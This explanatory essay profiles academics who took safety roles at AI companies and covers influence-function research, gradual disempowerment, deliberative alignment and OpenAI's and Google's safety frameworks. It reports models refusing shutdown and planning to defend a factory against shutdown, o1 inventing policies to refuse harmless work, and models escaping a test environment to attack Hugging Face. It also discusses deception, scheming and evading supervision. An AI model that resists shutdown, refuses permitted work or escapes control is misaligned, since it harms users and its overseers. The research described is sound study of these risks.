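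Much of the method came from the doctoral work of Juhan Bae, one of two Toronto students who worked on the project at Anthropic with Grosse. But even with enough compute, they could not have run it at this scale in Toronto, because Anthropic does not publish its models' weights or training data. Nelson Elhage, an Anthropic engineer, built the infrastructure.

### What the large models had learned from

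The study covered four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The most consistent finding was that larger models drew on more abstract connections. For the refusal to shut down, the smallest model's top results included a passage about Anglican bishops in colonial America, which shared little with the question except words such as "existing". The largest model's top result was a scene from a sequel to *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which the computer HAL seems lonely. Its second was about a man close to death in a desert and did not involve AI.

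Grosse and colleagues also translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish and measured how much the ten English texts that had most influenced the original affected the translations. The effect almost disappeared in the smallest model, but in the largest it was as strong as in English.

They found little sign that the models were reciting a few memorized passages. Some texts mattered far more than others, but many texts influenced a typical answer. When a model played a role, the most influential texts mostly described or showed similar behavior, which suggested imitation rather than planning. When the model was asked how a superintelligent agent would make paper clips, its answer included a plan to defend the factory against being shut down, and the influential texts included discussions of a well-known thought experiment about that scenario. The same question about staplers didn't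 produce such an answer.

They invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and tested which sentences would help a model learn it. Rewording the sentence made little difference as long as the office came before the name. To their surprise, when the name came first, the sentence helped no more than the name alone. Owain Evans and other researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts in one order and tested it on the other. It did no better than chance, a failure they called the reversal curse. Their result is good evidence for influence functions, because a separate experiment confirmed a weakness the method had pointed to.

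Li, Zhao and colleagues, however, found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blamed errors in approximating the inverse and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had settled. More fundamentally, they objected that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behavior. That objection also applies to the 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues, but the fine-tuning problem doesn't, because the study covered only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Grosse and colleagues had warned that the method would probably miss large reorganizations inside a network, and said they had not tested how well their narrower question captured what happens in training.

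Grosse has kept working on the problem and coauthored *What Is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, which uses influence functions to value training data. Others have made the technique easier to use with *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for tracing large models' behavior to their training data. Checking the results still takes a lot of computation. For *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, retraining the models to test the estimates took about 5,700 hours of GPU time. In 2023, Grosse most wanted a way to trace the effects of fine-tuning. He said that if a model ever started scheming against people, the cause would probably be some unintended consequence of fine-tuning.

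### Why Duvenaud changed subjects

Duvenaud's leave ended in October 2024. He told Filan that alignment research at Anthropic had been much smaller and more experimental when he arrived, and that many people with good judgment and technical skill were now doing it. He had tenure and some reputation, and he wanted to use them to study questions that nobody else had an incentive to work on.

Duvenaud chose to study what happens to people if alignment succeeds. For several years, including his time at Anthropic, he had been asking safety researchers what the plan was once someone built artificial general intelligence that could do nearly everything people can. He expected governments to demand a version that never refused their orders, and he could not see what would keep ordinary people in control after that. He still thought work on preventing a sudden AI takeover was badly underfunded, but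 he thought even fewer people were working on how to prevent a gradual loss of control.

Three months later he published *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) with Jan Kulveit and four others. A shorter version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning that summer.

### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

Most alignment researchers are trying to make AI systems reliably do what the people or organizations operating them want. Duvenaud and his coauthors think humanity could lose control of its future even if this succeeds, because governments, companies and cultures serve people less faithfully than they appear to.

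States currently need people to work, pay taxes and fight, and companies need them as workers and customers. Elections help, but Duvenaud thinks they give citizens less control than many suppose. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told Rob Wiblin, host of The 80,000 Hours Podcast, in August 2025.

AI could end that dependence. Once machines do a job better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't, even if the managers of both would rather keep people on. Duvenaud expects that letting a human surgeon operate will eventually look as reckless as letting a child do it. Economists often reply that people can always find something useful to do at some wage. Duvenaud answers that employees also need supervision and correction, which at some point outweigh the value of their work.

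People who lose their economic value then lose political influence. A state that gets its revenue from machines has less reason to educate its citizens or tolerate their protests. During the pandemic, Canadian truckers protested a vaccine rule by driving to the capital and honking for weeks, which they couldn't do in an automated economy because they wouldn't have the trucks. Duvenaud borrows a historical parallel from the political scientist Allan Dafoe: Prussia began educating commoners in the 1700s because armies with muskets needed better-trained soldiers, and its elites agreed to this only because rival states were doing the same. The competition that pushed rulers to share power then could also push them to take it back.

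The cultural part of the argument, which Duvenaud credits mainly to Kulveit, is less developed. Culture has had to suit people to some extent because only people could make it and pass it on. AI systems that talk mostly to one another could spread ideas that serve no human purpose. Duvenaud gives GPT-4o as an early example. OpenAI tried to retire the model in August 2025 but brought it back after an outcry from users who had grown attached to it. He admits that those users got what they wanted, but says that their attachment, which nobody had planned, still directed resources to a machine.

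Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. People without wages depend on government payments and need political influence to protect those payments, but they have less influence once the state no longer needs them. A culture that treats human interests as old-fashioned would make both the payments and the influence even harder to defend. *Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that this could amount to an existential catastrophe even if no one chose it or staged a takeover.

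### Would aligned AI prevent it?

The most serious objection is that if people own AI systems that really serve them, as the paper assumes, those systems will see the danger coming and help people avoid it. Tom Davidson, who studies how a small group could seize power with AI, makes this argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge. He also doubts that handing decisions to AI is bad, since humans are often selfish and incompetent and an aligned AI might run things better on their behalf. He guesses that such scenarios are ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

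Duvenaud agrees that aligned advisers are the best reason for hope. But he says people can see a disaster coming and still fail to stop it, as they have with wars. His other example is the heads of the AI companies, several of whom became convinced that AI threatened humanity's survival and responded by starting rival labs. He also doubts that governments will let citizens have AI that is fully on their side, since it would help them organize against the government. He expects a good future to involve handing over a great many decisions, provided that people would approve of the results if asked. He worries about a handover that competition forces on everyone.

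These replies show only that good advice might not be enough. Duvenaud concedes that he has no decisive argument against the possibility that people could go on living comfortably off a small share of a huge machine economy. His examples are also mixed. Saudi Arabia gets most of its wealth from oil and gives its people little political freedom, but Norway shared its oil wealth because a strong democratic government committed to doing so. This suggests that the institutions a country has before the change matter a great deal.

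Davidson's ratio may also separate risks that belong together. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is some gradual loss of human influence, followed by a coup or a failure of alignment that people are by then too weak to resist. Counting these faster disasters, he estimates a 70 to 80 percent chance that almost everything he values will be gone by 2100. He said the estimate would fall to 5 or 10 percent if he counted a world of flourishing machine successors as a good outcome. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption, made in gradual scenarios of this kind, that progress in AI will be uninterrupted.

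### What a company could do about it

When Wiblin asked whether AI companies or their staff could do much about the problem, Duvenaud said fixing it was basically beyond their scope. Their safety policies deal with sudden catastrophes, and he didn't see how one company could address something as diffuse as many people getting AI girlfriends and boyfriends. But he thought companies could help by measuring what was happening, and he praised Anthropic for publishing data on which jobs people use Claude for. In 2026, he, Mrinank Sharma and two others published a study of disempowerment in real-world use of language models. Sharma had also coauthored some of Duvenaud's earlier Anthropic papers.

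*Gradual Disempowerment* needed no secret model weights and hardly any compute, so Duvenaud gave up little by writing it at a university, where he also didn't have to put it through a company's publication review. He told Wiblin that tenure was doing what it was supposed to do by letting him pursue an unpopular idea outside his expertise. One drawback of the university was that most of his colleagues who took AGI seriously had left for AI companies, and many who stayed seemed to him dismissive of it. He has invited economists, historians and sociologists to do the analysis better than he can.

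### Duvenaud and Grosse since then

Duvenaud is still an associate professor at Toronto, where he holds a Schwartz Reisman Chair worth 500,000 Canadian dollars. He also helps lead the Schwartz Reisman Institute, which studies technology and society. His title at the institute is co-chair according to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, and co-director according to LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory. He is a director of the AI Safety Foundation and sits on a Canadian government advisory group on safe AI. He has supervised a MATS trainee's work on how people might lose control of aligned AI. In October 2025 he lectured on his Anthropic team's research in the University of Toronto's *Distinguished Lecture Series*, ending with problems that this kind of testing cannot address.

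One of his projects addresses the difficulty of predicting social change decades ahead. In 2026, he, Nick Levine and Alec Radford, one of the creators of OpenAI's GPT models, released talkie, a language model trained on text from before 1931. Researchers can ask a model like this to predict the headlines of 1940, check the answers, and then use the methods that worked to get forecasts from a current model. The main difficulty is keeping later knowledge out of the training text, since a single mislabeled document can reveal later events.

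He also spent nine months advising Workshop Labs, a start-up that wanted to give each person an AI assistant trained on their own data, so that people would profit from the automation of their work. He had warned the founders that they might speed up the race they hoped to make less harmful. Thinking Machines, another AI company, has since bought the start-up.

Grosse, also an associate professor with a Schwartz Reisman Chair, has kept his university funding while working at Anthropic. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, renewed his AI chair in 2023, and he received the Schmidt Sciences fellowship a year later. On his Toronto page, he describes his work at Anthropic as tracing models' behavior to their training data. The first research question he lists there is how to efficiently find which training examples were responsible when an AI system does something surprising.

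## Boaz Barak at Harvard and OpenAI

Boaz Barak, a professor of computer science at Harvard, has worked on safety at OpenAI since January 2024 while keeping his professorship. Like Aaronson, he is a theoretical computer scientist. He has published on computational complexity, cryptography and quantum computing, and wrote a graduate textbook on complexity with Sanjeev Arora. Some of his work deals with people who have a reason to cheat. He helped design a way for inspectors to confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning how it works. In 2023 he coauthored a proof that, under fairly natural assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark of the kind Aaronson was building while preserving the quality of the text.

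Barak knew people at OpenAI before he joined. He had written a paper with Sutskever in 2019 and spoken at an OpenAI workshop on alignment in February 2023. He was also already moving toward safety research at Harvard, where he and two colleagues received a National Science Foundation grant in 2023 for theoretical work on the safety of generative AI.

### From leave to two jobs

Barak's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists OpenAI under "Extended visits", and the last Harvard course it lists is from fall 2023. He was apparently on full leave for the next three semesters, which kept him within Harvard's limit of two successive years away. Barak announced on his homepage that he would work part-time at both Harvard and OpenAI from fall 2025, and he still described himself that way in August 2026.

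| | January 2024 to summer 2025 | Since fall 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | Apparently full leave; the kind is not public | Dual appointment; the split is not public |
| Who paid | Not public | Not public |
| Role at OpenAI | Member of technical staff | Member of technical staff, on the alignment team |
| Harvard post | Kept, as Gordon McKay Professor | Part-time, as Catalyst Professor |

Harvard's 20 percent limit on outside work means Barak could hardly have spent more than a day a week at OpenAI while holding a full-time post. He still has administrative duties at Harvard, where SEAS's *Boaz Barak* lists him as co-director of undergraduate studies in the spring. His homepage names four doctoral students and two postdocs. He is not looking for new students or postdocs to advise alone, but he may co-advise them with a colleague. He does not list OpenAI among his research funders.

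### Teaching a model the rules

Barak and fourteen others wrote the paper on deliberative alignment, a training method that OpenAI introduced in December 2024. Melody Guan was the lead author. OpenAI used the method on its o-series, its first reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Deliberative alignment trains a model to recall OpenAI's safety rules in that chain of thought and apply them to the request.

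OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives two reasons why earlier models still helped with harmful requests and refused harmless ones. Those models had to answer immediately, and they had to guess the rules from examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model does much of the rating, using written principles. OpenAI objected that in both methods the rules affect only the ratings, and the model being trained never learns their text.

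For deliberative alignment, OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but not yet to be safe. It collects requests and sorts them by the kind of danger they involve. For each request, it puts the relevant rules in the model's instructions and has the model reason about those rules before answering.

Suppose a user asks for a Spanish translation of "How do I build a bomb?", and the rules forbid instructions for making weapons but allow translation. In one attempt, the model refuses because of the word "bomb". In another, it reasons that the question contains no instructions, cites the rule on translation and translates it. A second model, the grader, scores both attempts using the same rules, and OpenAI keeps the good one.

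OpenAI then deletes the rules from the instructions and trains the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. If s stands for the rules, x for the request, c for the reasoning and y for the answer, the model G first generates

(c, y) ~ G( · | s, x)

and training then adjusts the model's parameters to increase

log G(c, y | x)

The rules s appear in the first expression but not in the second. The reasoning refers to the rules, so the model must learn them to make that reasoning likely. If OpenAI left the rules in the instructions, the model could keep copying from them without learning them.

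The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers more requests without seeing the rules. The grader, which can still see the rules, scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People have to write the rules, but they don't have to write or label the model's answers.

OpenAI illustrated the result with an example in which a user asked o1 for an untraceable way to handle payments for a porn site. The user wrote the request in a simple cipher and told the model not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message, noted that the cipher was probably a trick, reviewed the policy on helping people break the law, and refused.

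### Results in 2024 and since

In the system card for o1, the report it published on the model's safety, OpenAI (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier model that answered without a chain of thought:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests: safe answers | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic conversations from a public collection: safe answers | 94.5% | 98% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous: answered | 92.4% | 94% |
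| Harmful requests with images: safe answers | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless requests with images: answered | 48% | 96% |

The last two rows show why OpenAI measured both kinds of error. GPT-4o was slightly safer with images, but it refused about half of the harmless requests. But the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from deliberative alignment, because o1 was also better at reasoning in general.

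OpenAI also had another model look for deception in about 102,000 responses from the o1 family to artificial prompts. It flagged 180, and in 91 of them the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. When one user wanted help with a study plan for a Chinese university, the model concluded that this would be a form of academic cheating and refused. Mistakes like this are a plausible result of making a model work from memory, since it can recall rules that don't exist.

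In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the method good work for everyday safety, but said it "would scare the hell out of me" as the main strategy for more capable models. The rules can help a model with roughly the right goals avoid mistakes, but a model with bad goals would only get better at staying within the letter of the rules. Mowshowitz also worried that because models judge the answers used in training, any error in the initial setup could grow. The attacks OpenAI tested had mostly been designed for models that didn't reason this way. A reader asked what the model should do if one action carries a tiny risk of breaking a major rule and the alternative will almost certainly break a minor one. The method offers no general answer, so either the rules have to cover such conflicts or the model has to use its own judgment.

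The blogger Scott Alexander noted in *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* that o1 scored only about 95 percent on a benchmark of ordinary chat refusals, which he considered the easy part of the problem. He said the paper had mainly made him think harder about the model spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. If a company can reliably teach a model the contents of such a document, it matters a great deal who writes it.

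OpenAI published the method, so researchers elsewhere could try it on models with published weights. Jin, Wu and colleagues compared detailed safety codes with worked cases in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* and proposed training on cases as well as rules. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes experiments in which a strong reasoning model taught weaker ones. The researchers attributed unsafe behavior in the trained models to the base model, the version before safety training, and used this to make answers safer without further training. If they are right, the method teaches a model to reason safely but doesn't fully remove what it learned earlier.

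Another approach is to keep the rules in the prompt. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) tested 33 models this way and proposed having them deliberate over the rules when answering. A company could then change a rule without retraining the model, but it would have to include the rules in every request.

### A safety course at Harvard

Barak had given a three-hour lecture on AI safety in his deep learning course in spring 2023. In fall 2025, his first semester back, he taught a graduate course on it, CS 2881R. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, called it Harvard's first AI safety course in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. MIT students could also apply, and every applicant had to submit a homework assignment to be considered.

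The lectures covered training methods, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), regulation, and the economic effects of AI. Barak called the course a "tasting menu" and worried that students learned less when the lectures became too philosophical. Each week a group of students ran a small experiment related to the lecture and presented it even if it had failed. The first experiment was on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others.

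The students also did final projects, which are collected in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025). Wirattawut Boonbandansook, Jay Chooi and two others studied how one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. For example, a model with a preference for owls can generate lists of numbers that pass the preference to a second model.

Of the 65 students, 44 responded to the official evaluation (Harvard, 2025). They rated the course 4.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.99 for the department, but only 35 students gave a rating, and all of them had applied to take the course.

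Barak's job at OpenAI was part of the course's appeal for at least one student. In a post about the first lecture, written with fellow students Siwek and Wang, Chooi gave Barak's industry expertise as a reason for enrolling. About a month into the semester, Barak described how the job had affected the course in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025). He said it was easier to get speakers from OpenAI, and that he knew topics such as deliberative alignment and the model spec more deeply. In the comments he added that he had inside knowledge of which colleagues would suit a lecture. He also listed seven confirmed speakers from outside the company, including three from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind.

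The course may also have benefited OpenAI, without any loss to the students. After the lecture on the model spec, the students wrote their own specs in groups, and Barak said the discussion might inform his thinking about future changes to OpenAI's. He also valued talking with people outside the "SF bubble", including engineers and law students.

### Barak's views, and what he discloses

Barak defines AI safety broadly. In *Thoughts on AI safety* (2023), written before he joined OpenAI, his definition included deaths caused by malfunctioning self-driving cars. *Call for suggestions*, in which he asked for advice on the course, lists dangers ranging from bias and surveillance to arms races and loss of control. He wanted the course to borrow from fields such as aviation safety and nuclear arms control.

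In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Barak told students there was a significant chance that AI would change the world profoundly, and referred them to two of his essays. One of them, *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, argues that alignment is about robust, reasonable compliance, not loving humanity. This is very different from the formal account of loving humanity that Sutskever had wanted from Aaronson, and it fits a method that teaches a model written rules.

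Barak names both employers on his homepage, in his short biography and on his forum profile. He used that profile to publish comments on the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude in January 2026. He brought up the course's "potential conflict of interest" himself and said he wasn't yet sure how well he was handling it. Students who know about the conflict can take it into account, but most can't check what he tells them about OpenAI's unpublished work, and he may not be free to tell them everything he knows.

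### The dispute of 2018

Computer scientists had argued about dual appointments long before Barak took one. In July 2018, Facebook announced that it had hired five professors from Carnegie Mellon, the University of Washington, Oxford and Berkeley, who all kept university posts. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, defended the practice, saying that these professors still taught, advised students and published, much as professors of medicine, law and business do alongside their outside work. Students gained access to Facebook's computers and researchers, and the company gave millions of dollars to the schools it hired from.

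Ben Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros replied with a blog post titled "You Cannot Serve Two Masters", which argued that dual affiliation harms students and holds back research and innovation, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018). LeCun spent 80 percent of his time at Facebook. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, suggested an even split, and the critics Axios interviewed preferred that companies give universities more money instead.

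The critics' concern about students partly applies to Barak. He is not taking on new doctoral students as sole adviser, and if all of a department's senior professors did the same, it would soon train fewer researchers. But he apparently taught no Harvard courses during his full leave, and after he went part-time he taught 65 students a subject that few other Harvard professors could have covered from experience. Those students were better off with him part-time than on full leave. Whether they would have been better off still with him full-time depends on whether he would have stayed at Harvard without the OpenAI job, and he hasn't said.

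LeCun also responded to the charge that Facebook was emptying departments, telling GeekWire that it hired only one or two people from each school and was "not too possessive" about intellectual property. A critic had complained to GeekWire that the company went after one department's entire language-processing faculty, at first with offers of 80 percent time. Barak's appointment is one post in a large department, so it does little harm of this kind, but even if one company limits its hiring at a university, its competitors can still recruit there.

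Barak's research supports both sides. He wrote the two newest papers on his 2025 CV with OpenAI colleagues about OpenAI's models, and critics had feared that professors would be drawn toward a company's problems in this way. But he went to OpenAI to work on those problems, and others have been able to test deliberative alignment because OpenAI published it. In 2018 professors could take such publication for granted. *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?* (Matthews, 2018) reports that Zoubin Ghahramani, who was then at both Cambridge and Uber, said the norm in machine learning favored openness and no single paper would decide which company won. Frontier labs now keep many of their models' details secret, so a professor who also works at one has more to keep from university colleagues.

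LeCun's comparison with medicine fits Barak poorly, because Barak teaches AI safety while working for a company whose products are part of the subject. A surgeon who also teaches seldom teaches students to judge whether the hospital's owner is a danger to the public. A closer comparison would be a professor of drug safety on the staff of a drug company. James Williams, a former Google strategist who was studying at Oxford, told Matthews that researchers with ties to tech companies were not yet as sensitive to conflicts of interest as people in pharmaceutical research.

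A professor can also hold back criticism of a company without being asked to. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, admitted that he wouldn't publicly criticize a company over a passing frustration, because it was usually part of a bigger relationship. Jitendra Malik, one of the professors Facebook hired, said its researchers could publish results that made the company look bad. Germany's Max Planck Society avoided the problem by forbidding joint appointments. Barak's openness about his two employers helps in part, but it can't show what he would have written about OpenAI if he didn't work there.

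It is hard to tell whether such appointments have become rarer. Facebook had at least a dozen AI researchers in dual roles in 2018. It was still promoting the arrangement in December 2021, when it profiled Shawndra Hill, a research manager who also taught marketing part-time at Columbia (Facebook, 2021). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given no comparable figures for their safety teams. Barak's and Grosse's positions show that frontier labs still agree to dual appointments, but two cases are too few to establish a trend.

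## Aleksander Mądry and Anca Dragan as heads of safety teams

Aleksander Mądry of MIT and Anca Dragan of UC Berkeley took more senior posts than Aaronson, Grosse and Barak, who went to AI companies as researchers, and Duvenaud, who led a small team. Mądry set up OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023 to find out whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. Dragan took charge of a new AI Safety and Alignment organization at Google DeepMind in early 2024.

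Mądry was known for research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. Dragan runs a Berkeley laboratory that studies how robots and other AI systems can work with people. She had also been a research scientist at Waymo, the self-driving car company that began at Google.

| | Mądry | Dragan |
|---|---|---|
| University arrangement | Leave from MIT | Time split between Berkeley and the company |
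| Who paid | Not established | Not established |
| Company post | Head of Preparedness, OpenAI | Head of AI Safety and Alignment, Google DeepMind |
| Dates in the post | 2023 to July 2024 | From early 2024; still at the company in September 2025 |
| Powers | Tested models and made recommendations; management decided | Runs the safety teams; formal say over releases unclear |
| Status in December 2026 | Not established; OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning in July 2024 | Not established |

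When Google announced the new organization, TechCrunch reported that Dragan would divide her time between two posts, so she had something close to a dual appointment. The safety research group FAR.AI also lists both posts in an undated profile of her.

### OpenAI's rules of December 2023

"We really need to have science," Mądry said in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). His team produced OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which set out how the company would test its models for catastrophic risks and how it would respond to the results. It defined a catastrophe as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or many people killed or severely harmed.

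The framework covered four categories of risk:

- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- persuasion
- model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research

The team was also supposed to look for dangers that nobody had thought of yet.

Each category had four levels. For weapons, a model was at Low if it helped no more than a textbook or a search engine. At Medium it gave meaningful help to experts. At High it could help someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create a known threat, and at Critical it could help anyone do so. The other categories defined the levels differently. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reached Critical if it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

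OpenAI scored each risk twice, first without safeguards and then with them, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or limiting who could use it. For the first score, testers tried to produce the worst case they could, using the best prompts they knew and fine-tuning copies of the model for the misuse in question. The team had to repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.

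OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower in every category after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored High or lower. The score before safeguards determined how well the company had to protect the model from theft, since a thief could get around the safeguards. Those protections had to be in place by the time a model reached High.

Suppose OpenAI is training a model that stays at Medium or lower in three of the categories. The result then depends on weapons:

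| Test | Before safeguards | After safeguards | Release? | Further development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. During training | High | High | No | Yes |
| 2. With better safeguards | High | Medium | Yes | Yes |
| 3. After much more training | Critical | Critical | No | No |
| 4. With stricter safeguards | Critical | High | No | Yes |

In the first test, a student who has taken one biology course could use the model to create a known threat, and the early safeguards don't prevent it. OpenAI may continue training but has to tighten security. It then improves the safeguards until only experts get meaningful help, and releases the model.

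Further training makes the model useful to people with no training at all, and the old safeguards fail. OpenAI must stop making the new version more capable, but it may still work on making it safer. Stricter safeguards bring the score down to High, so development can resume, provided OpenAI also has dependable evidence that the model won't start Critical-level tasks on its own. OpenAI still can't release the new version. Low scores in the other three categories make no difference, because the framework didn't average scores across categories.

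Mądry's team ran these tests and sent a monthly report to the company's leadership, its board and a Safety Advisory Group of people from across the company. The team could ask for a faster review in an emergency. But Mądry couldn't stop a release, because the chief executive, or someone he chose, decided on releases, and only the board could reverse those decisions. Leadership also appointed the advisory group and could act without it.

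### Mądry's removal

OpenAI moved Mądry to another job in July 2024, seven months after it published the framework. Palazzolo broke the story in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, for the technology news site The Information. Mądry's new job was research on AI reasoning, according to *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, a CNBC report carried by NBC Connecticut.

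Altman presented the move as a promotion of sorts, saying Mądry was working on a "very important research project". A spokesperson said Mądry would have a bigger role in the research organization (Reuters, 2024). Two OpenAI executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, took over the team. Altman called this part of "unifying our safety work", according to Verdict, which described Mądry's absence from the post as temporary.

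Critics saw Mądry's reassignment as another loss for safety at OpenAI, which had broken up the Superalignment team two months earlier. A former senior employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that Mądry had once been "the only person in there with a safety-focused role" who had any power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained, and he thought people were giving up one by one.

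OpenAI reassigned Mądry less than a week before a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman about safety at the company, so the letter is unlikely to have caused the move. Altman's explanation could be true, because reasoning became central to OpenAI's models that autumn, when it released the first of the o-series. But even if OpenAI gained from Mądry's research, the Preparedness team lost the head who had built it, and he had not returned to the post by the following spring.

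### The team and the rules after Mądry

Weng left OpenAI in November 2024. Candela gave up the post around March 2025 and became, in his words, "an intern" on a team working on healthcare. OpenAI told Obsolete that it had put the Safety Advisory Group in charge of all safety governance and divided the preparedness work among several teams.

The day after Candela announced his change of job, OpenAI published a second version of the framework. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and has only two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and said it would deal with that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models, according to Fortune (2025).

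Fortune also reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, after previously ruling out anything above medium. The change was smaller than this suggests, because the 2023 rules already allowed OpenAI to release a model that scored High before safeguards if it scored Medium with them. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that make the risks "sufficiently" small, which leaves more to the judgment of the people deciding. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

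Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see an update but objected that OpenAI had quietly dropped its promise to test models fine-tuned for dangerous tasks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an AI safety forum, praised the new version for taking the danger of a misaligned model inside the company seriously. It also pointed out that the framework committed OpenAI to little, because it didn't specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked. According to Fortune, OpenAI would consider releasing a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one.

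OpenAI reorganized its safety work again in 2026. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that one executive would take charge of both research and safety. In August, Constantin (2026) relayed in *OpenAI preparedness team* a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders of its work on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, separate people are responsible for separate risks.

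That summer, unreleased OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also promised to revise the framework. It told reporters that it was tightening its standards more broadly and not simply reacting to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

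Mądry's team had imagined something similar in one of the 2023 framework's two worked examples, a forecast that a model would reach Critical in cybersecurity, after which OpenAI would halt its development until safeguards were ready. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, and described stronger safeguards for the model's release. The 2023 release rule would have been hard to meet, because those safeguards would have had to bring the score down two levels, to Medium. OpenAI has since released Astra models. In late September it was still writing a framework for *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its guidelines for the written evidence it wants before continuing any major training run.

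### Dragan at Google DeepMind

The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reports secondhand that Dragan joined Google DeepMind because she needed the company's data, compute and budget to do frontier safety research. Its article, *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), is about AI companies draining universities of talent.

Dragan's organization combined a new team for the safety of artificial general intelligence with an existing group called Scalable Alignment, according to Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms*, a summary of TechCrunch's article. The organization also dealt with everyday problems such as bad medical advice and bias. Dragan told TechCrunch that she wanted models to understand people's values better, including how those values differ and change, and "to know what they don't know". She also wanted models to resist attacks and help people supervise them.

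Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few months after Dragan's appointment, and has revised it three times. The first version covered autonomy, biological and cyber threats, and AI research itself (Google DeepMind, 2024). In February 2025, the company added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals that its developers didn't intend (Google DeepMind, 2025). It added harmful manipulation in a third version that September (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Dragan evidently had a part in the framework, but it is a company policy and she had coauthors on the September announcement, so it's hard to tell which changes were hers.

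The latest version Google DeepMind lists is 3.1, from April 2026. Google's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for some risks. A model reaches one of these if it understands its own situation and can evade basic supervision well enough that Google can't rule out it seriously undermining human control. Google then has to assess the risk periodically, including the risk from using the model inside the company.

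### How the two companies' rules differ

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google runs "early warning" tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level. If a model reaches one, its developers must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an authorized person must approve it before release.

| | OpenAI, December 2023 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 |
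|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Cyber, weapons, persuasion, autonomy | Cyber, biological and chemical weapons, AI self-improvement | Cyber, weapons, manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
| Release | Medium or lower after safeguards | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | Remaining risk judged acceptable |
| Further development | High or lower after safeguards | At Critical, safeguards needed during development | Adequate security for the model's weights |
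| Who decides | Leadership; the board can reverse | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" |

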